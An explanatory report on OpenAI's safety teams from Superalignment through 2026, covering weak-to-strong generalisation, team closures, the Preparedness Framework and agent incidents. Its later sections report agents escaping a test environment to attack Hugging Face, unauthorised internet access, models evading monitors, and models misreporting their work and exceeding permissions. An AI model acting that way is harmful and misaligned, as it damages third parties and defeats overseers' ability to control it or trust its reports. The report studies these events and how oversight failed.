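The team first trained a small model on a task using correct answers. That model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the team trained a large model on those flawed labels. To see how well the large model could have done, they trained another copy of it on the correct answers. They repeated this on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

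Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%. If the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's flawed labels, it has recovered half the gap. Recovering 0% of the gap means it only matched the small model, and recovering 100% means the flawed labels did no harm.

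A student can outperform its teacher here because it learned a great deal from its earlier training on text, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. But it may also learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

The large models consistently did better than their supervisors, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, treats as the paper's main finding. Plain training still left much of the gap. The researchers narrowed it on most language tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With this change, a GPT-4 model trained by a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on the language tasks. Results were much weaker for predicting people's preferences, which companies use to train chatbots.

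Kahn described the experiment as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, which overstates it. The researchers measured accuracy on questions with known answers. The large model had no goals of its own to protect and no reason to deceive its supervisor. It had also been trained on much human writing about similar tasks, whereas a superintelligence may need to do things no person has written about. Burns and his colleagues acknowledged that human errors might be easier for a very capable model to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4, in which case it would copy more of them.

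Even so, the experiment gave researchers something they could repeat and improve. *Beyond the Black Box* describes several later proofs about when a student will beat its teacher. Under certain simplifying assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree, though a student that copies its teacher perfectly does no better than the teacher. For example, if the teacher's squared error is 10 and the disagreement between them is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

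*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. When the strong model can already answer a question, it trains on its own prediction instead of the weak label. On three of OpenAI's benchmarks, this worked better than always using the weak labels. Researchers were still publishing on weak-to-strong generalization in May 2026, when *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) appeared. It cites a paper warning that strong models may deceive weak ones in this setup, which is the case that matters most for superintelligence.

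Leike told Filan that he had at first wanted to avoid relying on how models generalise to work nobody checks, because researchers understood it so poorly. By July 2023 he hoped to train one model using this kind of generalisation and another through scalable oversight, and have each check the other's answers. The team closed before it could report whether that worked.

### From the board crisis to the closure

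Sutskever led the team and sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, so Superalignment had direct access to the people who could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 he voted with three other directors to fire Altman, and he gave Altman the news himself. The board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", as Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, later reminded him in a letter. That complaint was more about honesty than about any safety decision. When the staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

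After Altman's return, Sutskever left the board. He officially remained an employee but never came back to work. According to some reports, he led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it after November.

Five of these sources said the team's problems with compute then got worse. They thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its share of compute. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

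In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Leike resigned the same week and wrote in posts on May 17 that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years.

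Besides complaining about his own team's compute, Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He did not think the company was on course to get these right. He soon joined Anthropic.

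OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. The team's first milestone was still a year away. John Schulman, another co-founder, became the scientific lead for alignment work. About three months later, in August 2024, he too left for Anthropic. Schulman said that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI.

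OpenAI presented the closure as a way to bring the researchers closer to the rest of the company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that the company had moved them into its broader research arm. Despite his headline, he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and wrote that safety work needed a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They added that it was fine if meeting the company's safety bar delayed a release. Kahn read the post as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the models OpenAI was building.

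### Why the team closed

The simplest explanation is that the team lost its leaders, which accounts for why it closed when it did but not for why OpenAI chose not to rebuild it. Sutskever's absence from November fits what most of Kahn's sources said about compute, and OpenAI broke up the group within days of Leike's resignation. But OpenAI could have appointed a new head, since it had a co-founder willing to lead alignment research and about 25 people to do it, slightly more than when the team began.

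There is more evidence that the team lost a fight over resources. Leike complained publicly that it was short of compute, and Kahn's sources described the refusals in detail. Saunders (2024), a former member, testified to the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". These accounts all come from people sympathetic to the team, and some may come from the same people. Schulman's statement is also some evidence against them, though he was describing the company after the closure.

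Every research group in an AI company wants more processors than it gets, so a shortage alone would not show that OpenAI had turned against the team. There are no public figures on how often managers refused other teams' requests, which would help for comparison. But OpenAI had made its pledge to show that this work would have compute. If Superalignment had to compete for it every quarter like every other team, the pledge gave it little protection.

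OpenAI's own explanation was a change in research strategy, based on the view that researchers learn more from testing real models than from preparing for systems that don't exist. That view is plausible, but Superalignment was a poor example of the work OpenAI wanted to leave behind. Its main experiment used GPT-4, and Leike wanted to show that its methods worked on the next model. He had told Filan that one reason to be at OpenAI was to work closely with the teams that built its products. Altman and Brockman also set out their approach only after the resignations, when they needed to answer Leike.

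The change of strategy and the fight over compute may have reflected the same disagreement. Managers who thought the team's research less useful than work on current models would have had an honest reason to refuse it compute. Tech Brew reported that Altman later told the New Yorker that his outlook did not fit well with much of the traditional work on AI safety. If he already felt that way in 2023, the team depended on Sutskever to argue its case from the beginning. Most likely, the team was short of compute early, lost its strongest advocate in November, and then lost Leike because he could no longer get what he thought the work needed. OpenAI's records of the refused requests, including the reasons managers gave at the time, would show whether the strategy changed before or after the refusals.

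## OpenAI's later safety teams and their merger into research, 2023 to 2026

Four safety units besides Superalignment operated at OpenAI between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI has closed two of them, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and placed a third, Safety Systems, under a research executive. It denies a press report that it disbanded the fourth, Preparedness. The dispute over Superalignment was mostly about compute, but reporting lines and launch authority matter more for these four because much of what they produced was advice and test results, which help only if someone with power acts on them.

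### AGI Readiness

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world could cope with AGI. Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, defined readiness roughly as being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He said his advice was for executives and the board. He had spent six years at OpenAI, including a period as head of policy research. The team also included a group of economists until shortly before the team ended.

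Brundage resigned in October 2024 and wrote in his farewell message that OpenAI was splitting up the team. The economists would work for Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and everyone else would join other teams. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify which ones.

Brundage's main complaint was that OpenAI's limits on what its researchers published had "become too much" for him. He thought an AI company could reasonably set some limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. Fortune pointed out that he was not the first to have this problem, since Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, over a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage also wanted to be independent, and he felt he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI still needed to do. His message does not make clear whether he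 thought he had finished advising them or that repeating himself would make no difference. He left on friendly terms, and OpenAI offered to support his later work.

In a longer essay he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. This is milder than it sounds, because he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree, and he treated whether they would be ready in time as a separate question. But if the leaders did agree, they closed a team working on a gap they knew about, without publicly naming another team to take over all of its work.

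### Rosie Campbell's testimony

In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team in 2024, as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She described the team's closure to a jury in Oakland. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried especially about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability. She said she had watched OpenAI focus less on research and more on commercial products. After the November 2023 board crisis, she was concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

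When OpenAI dissolved the team, it let members look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the jury it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done".

On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. The question reflected a common defence of OpenAI's commercial turn, that products and investors pay for the mission. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed the compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That is a fair answer for a team that mainly gave advice, but it works less well for alignment research, since Leike had resigned from Superalignment partly because he could not get enough compute.

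Her dates also differ from earlier reports. According to The Mendocino Voice's summary of her evidence, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both AGI Readiness and Superalignment. Reporters had covered Superalignment's closure that May, and Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness in October. The earlier dates are more reliable because they come from reports made at the time. The mistake may be the newspaper's, since it does not quote her on this point. This version makes the closures look like one decision, but they were five months apart and each followed the resignation of a different leader.

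Campbell's account of why she left is more useful than her chronology. It fits an earlier PC Gamer report, *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, which placed her departure in a wave of resignations by safety staff who often cited changes in culture and too little investment in safety. Still, she was a witness for one side. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned a charitable mission to enrich insiders, so the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI should have kept the team.

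### Mission Alignment

On September 25, 2024, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved them to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", and in July he told colleagues that he was leaving after nine years.

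The team's name misled people. The team was concerned with a company's aims, whereas Superalignment was concerned with those of an AI system. Gizmodo wrote that the team seemed to be the successor to Superalignment, and other lists of OpenAI's closed safety teams put the two side by side as if they had done similar work. Achiam's background as a safety researcher probably made the mistake easier.

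Mission Alignment was more closely connected to AGI Readiness. Brundage wrote in his farewell message that he was working with Achiam to move some of his team's projects to the new group. Technical alignment research continued elsewhere in OpenAI, first under John Schulman and by 2026 under Mia Glaese.

When Mission Alignment closed, OpenAI lost a team of seven whose job was to promote the company's mission, rather than a group of researchers who knew how to control AI systems. It is hard to tell how much the team achieved in less than a year and a half, because "promoting" a mission could mean anything from giving talks to new staff to challenging executives over a launch.

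### Safety Systems and the July 2026 reorganisation

Safety Systems had the most direct connection to OpenAI's products. Johannes Heidecke joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over the unit in 2024 from Lilian Weng, who left to co-found the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Heidecke's work included model alignment, rule-based rewards, and responsibility for testing models for potentially dangerous capabilities under the Preparedness Framework. Rule-based rewards are a training method in which one AI model scores another model's answers against written rules.

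In July 2026 Heidecke told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Glaese, who was already head of alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. In a memo seen by Zeff, who reported the news for Wired, Chen explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened the time between releases, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

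Jain got Heidecke's job, and Glaese, the new vice-president, is one level above her. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* wrongly described the vice-president as replacing Heidecke's role. By August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety, without the word "interim".

To illustrate Chen's argument, suppose a company used to release a model every six months and now releases one every three. A safety team that first sees each model when training ends must either test it in half the time or test two at once. If the team joins while researchers are still planning the training, it can ask for changes before they become expensive and prepare its tests in advance.

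The memo presents the faster pace as something safety staff must adapt to. But a safety team that can't keep up might also reasonably ask the company to release models less often. After the reorganisation, that request would go to an executive who is also responsible for research. Glaese may be more sympathetic than most because she came from alignment work rather than products, but her successor might have a different background.

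That week OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6, which it said showed concerning kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. This fits both Chen's view that the demands on safety were growing and the critics' view that OpenAI was moving too fast.

Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. If so, the independence that critics feared losing in July was either recent or incomplete. Chen thanked Heidecke for his contributions but gave no reason for his departure, so it is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger or OpenAI used his departure as an opportunity to merge the teams.

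### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team began in October 2023. It assessed catastrophic risks, including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and models' ability to act more autonomously. The team also designed ways to contain those risks.

OpenAI's Preparedness team had trouble keeping a leader. Aleksander Mądry, its first head, moved to work on AI reasoning in mid-2024, and Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that other researchers in the department left soon afterwards. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had given up the post by spring 2025 to become, in his own words, an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised the job that December with base pay of up to $555,000 a year.

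Dylan Scandinaro became head of Preparedness in February 2026. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and promised to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that advanced AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". By August he had moved to studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. TNW called this a narrower brief and probably a harder one. Recursive self-improvement is close to the centre of the long-term worry about superintelligence, so the move doesn't look like a demotion of that concern, though it meant he left Preparedness after about half a year.

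Accounts differed that August on whether the team still existed after he moved. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, but OpenAI told TNW and ETV Bharat that it remained and that the leaders of its three subjects all reported to Jain.

Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI cut jobs. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* referred to staff cuts and linked them to OpenAI's planned stock market listing and Altman's instruction to drop "side quests". TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Neither outlet named anyone dismissed from the team.

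The evidence for the Financial Times' version is that the head moved to other work, the duties went to several people, and OpenAI did not name a new head. In OpenAI's favour, the three subjects still have leaders, who share a manager, and the company has continued to assess models under the framework. But OpenAI's statement mentions only those leaders and their manager, not anyone whose whole job is to run Preparedness. OpenAI may well have kept the work and the name but lost the dedicated team.

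Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced in October that he would return, because he thought AI had entered a different phase in which safety had to become a central priority. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to help with questions about the pace of AI progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy. This gives someone with experience of Preparedness access to a very senior executive. Neither man stated Mądry's new title, and nothing in their posts suggests that he will run his old team.

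### How the Preparedness Framework assigns decisions

The dispute over the team matters less if the rules for releasing a model don't depend on the team. Those rules are in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It covers new risks of "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could lead to such harm.

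Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it could open up an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* explains that the Critical level in cybersecurity involves finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities, and planning and carrying out novel attacks, with little or no human involvement.

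A decision passes through several hands:

1. Technical staff test the model and report on its capabilities and on the safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do.
3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

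The Preparedness team contributed at the start of this process. It could warn the company that a model was dangerous, but it could not block the model's release. The leadership decided whether to launch, under the board's supervision, and reorganising the safety teams does not change that.

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its safety framework requires it to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This is a real commitment, but OpenAI judges its own compliance, including which safeguards are sufficient. The 2025 version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). A company might defend this clause by arguing that its own restraint does little good once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. Critics can reply that a safeguard is weak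 if a company can loosen it because a competitor was careless.

The board's oversight depends on what directors hear, a weakness that a written procedure can't remove. At the Musk trial, the jury watched a recorded deposition by Natasha McCauley, who had voted to fire Altman in 2023. She said the nonprofit structure needed leaders to keep the board informed, and that she and her colleagues "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She left the board before the framework came out, so her evidence doesn't cover how the present committee works.

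Musk's lawyers raised a more specific allegation with David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. They claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Assuming these claims were true, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

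In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and another approached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI statement from that month, the Safety Advisory Group still helps review decisions and a board committee oversees them.

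OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document applies parts of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach.

### What the change could alter in practice

The three research leaders whom OpenAI named in August each cover one of the framework's three categories, so someone is still responsible for each kind of risk. The most likely loss is oversight of how risks combine across categories. For example, a model might score just below the High level in both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Both leaders could truthfully report that it has not crossed their threshold. Someone who read the two reports together might notice that the model could use its research skills to improve its hacking, and ask for another test. Jain is in a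 position to do this, but she also manages the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

The merger may also help. TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where the company files warnings and forgets them, and that its members may be far from the people who understand the model best. A biologist working beside the model's developers might learn about a worrying result the day it appears.

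Independence is harder to assess. The subject leaders report to Jain, who reports to the vice-president of research and safety, so discouraging test results now pass through a manager with research goals. The Safety Advisory Group should protect against this because it reviews the evidence separately, but how well it does so depends on its members. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group in spring 2025. She left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). She may have given up the chair before then.

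She left in the same month as Heidecke and Achiam, and the Financial Times reported that Preparedness also stopped being a separate team that month. OpenAI therefore lost a great deal of experience at once, regardless of how it reorganised its teams. Who now chairs the Safety Advisory Group probably matters more for launch decisions than whether Preparedness still counts as a team.

In September, soon after the merger, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. Glaese and Jain presented the decision to reporters, and Glaese admitted that the extra security measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". Safety leaders inside research were willing to apply the strictest category to a major product and accept some disruption, which is good evidence that the merger had not made the framework meaningless. It is weaker evidence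 about ordinary launches, because OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and ignoring the threshold would have been unusually risky.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned in early October. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being careful enough, and that the industry needed safeguards closer to those in aviation or nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. Robinson's complaint was about OpenAI's culture, which he called broken, and a new reporting line may do little to improve or worsen it.

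### The four units compared

Only Mission Alignment has a published headcount among the figures below. None of the four units had recognised authority to stop a launch.

| Unit | Remit | Size | Head | Reporting line | Dates and fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Unknown | Miles Brundage, as senior adviser | Advised executives and the board; formal line unknown | Closed in October 2024; staff moved to other teams |
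| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission | 7 | Joshua Achiam | Unknown | September 2024 to early 2026; staff moved to other teams |
| Safety Systems | Align OpenAI's models and test them for dangerous capabilities | Unknown | Lilian Weng until 2024; Johannes Heidecke until July 2026; then Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, from July 2026 | Still operating, within research |
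| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from advanced models and design ways to contain them | Unknown | Aleksander Mądry until mid-2024; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela until 2025; Dylan Scandinaro from February to July 2026; no separate head named since | Subject leaders report to Jain | Began in October 2023; the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

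## OpenAI's safety decisions during the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access when it should have had none.

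The attack began a day after the press reported that OpenAI was placing its safety teams under a research executive. The next four months therefore tested whether safety staff inside a research organisation could get work stopped. Several of the decisions below concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI stopped |
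|---|---|---|
| July 10 | Press reports the reorganisation | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing, as OpenAI had not noticed |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects a break-in on its own network and links it to Hugging Face | The hacking tests, then other risky research runs |
| August 7 | OpenAI says its next model, Astra, may have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
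| August 18 | OpenAI announces a training pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until August 28 |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical | Nothing further; release began on September 3 |
| September 20 | A research model gains limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, for 11 days |
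| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Nothing |

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to a hacking test. They decided the test did not need to stop, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. By July 4 the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed on July 7, OpenAI wrote in its technical report. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

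The people who responded in June knew that agents were passing messages to one another, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about this or how much it mattered. OpenAI has conceded that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

People close to the models spotted problems early, as supporters of integrated safety work would expect, but no one who received the warning both understood it and stopped the tests. The July merger can't explain this failure, because most of it happened while OpenAI still had a separate Preparedness team, so it reflects poorly on the older arrangement too.

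OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have prevented the attack. They were already reading the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most internal coding agents, but OpenAI had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because it describes the system as it was in late August, after OpenAI had learned from the attack. Even so, the gap was in where OpenAI used the monitors, and closing it required someone to insist that tests for dangerous abilities needed as much supervision as training.

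### The first stop and the August pause

Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16. On July 19 a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, and incident responders began shutting down the tests less than six hours later. They did not yet know that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison's (2026) reconstruction in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

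Outside pressure therefore doesn't explain the first stop. But the stop came about a week too late to prevent the harm, and the people who made it were responding to a break-in at their own company. OpenAI calls them incident responders, so the stop is weak evidence about how much power its safety researchers have.

OpenAI then halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning but did not give its start date or name anyone who proposed or ordered it. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*,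 2026). No leading rival had announced such a pause at the time, but Anthropic revealed its own about two weeks later (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

OpenAI slowed Astra, which had played no part in the attack, because internal tests suggested that the model's hacking ability might have reached the Critical level. Before it was sure of the rating, OpenAI paused work that lacked the safeguards required at that level, and a White House official said the company had told the government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the clearest case of OpenAI following its own written rule. It is still unclear who made the decision, and whether managers would have been as cautious in June.

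OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a figure for the cost. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and gave safety and alignment work priority in the new, more secure test environments. It estimated that the expanded monitoring used extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute needed to run the monitored models. Readers who remember the 2023 pledge to Superalignment may overestimate this commitment, because the 20% is a share of the monitored models' compute, not of OpenAI's total compute.

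The most useful change for safety staff was a new rule about severe alerts. The monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams together, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the staff on call let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

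The rule covers work in progress, not product launches, and its effect depends largely on who can lift a pause. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 still listed "clarify decision rights", including the right to approve a restart, among the things its new procedure would do. The company had been running agents capable of attacking other businesses without having clearly settled who could make these decisions.

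Outsiders have checked little of this account. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period starts after the missed warnings and ends before the alert of July 19. They investigated how the agents behaved, so their findings don't establish which managers knew what or who decided to stop.

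### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post, it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it began the release two days later. The rating itself did not delay the release, but the suspicion that Astra would earn it had already slowed the model for almost four weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its protections and decided to restrict access to the most advanced hacking features.

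OpenAI had some evidence that the time was well spent. It built tests from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it. The July attack had shown that formal safety checks were needed before launch.

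But other results gave OpenAI a reason to wait. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had just made those monitors a main defence against another attack. The company argued that the worst results came from tests in which Astra was told to hide, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. That is a fair argument for release, but it relies on Astra behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

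At the launch, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it lacked confidence in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI paused training again.

### The September pause

OpenAI found on September 20 that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI said it contained the incident. It then suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models until October 1. This suspension was broader than the August pause in reinforcement learning, although the incident that led to it was much smaller.

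In August, TNW had proposed testing OpenAI's new structure by whether the company announced its next pause itself or left someone else to discover it. OpenAI announced this pause itself but did not identify in its reports who ordered it, so it is hard to credit any particular team.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break through its defences, and it fixed the previously unknown weaknesses they found. It also improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. The main condition for restarting was that the most advanced models would train without live internet access. They now practise on stored copies of web pages, which lowers the risk but makes their training less realistic.

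OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that take some effort. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood published a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

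### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and clearing GPT-6.2

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety staff had influence. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Researchers flagged problems during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor, but it was more deceptive. It sometimes misreported its actions and exceeded its permissions.

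OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" or in how it told users about its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI announced this shortly before its developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a flagship product. The company did not say how much the decision cost, and it is unclear whether Jain made the decision, recommended it or only presented it.

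OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work. Safety staff and product managers could have reached the same conclusion, so the decision doesn't show who would win if they disagreed. OpenAI could also still sell other models. It already had a cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on the market when it published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November.

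OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days after shelving 6.1. In the accompanying safety report, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded by widening monitoring, strengthening containment of internal training and testing, and tightening access to versions with fewer restrictions.

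GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. But it was better at evading monitors in some tests, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Those omissions resemble one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved 6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than 6.1 on this point, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show that.

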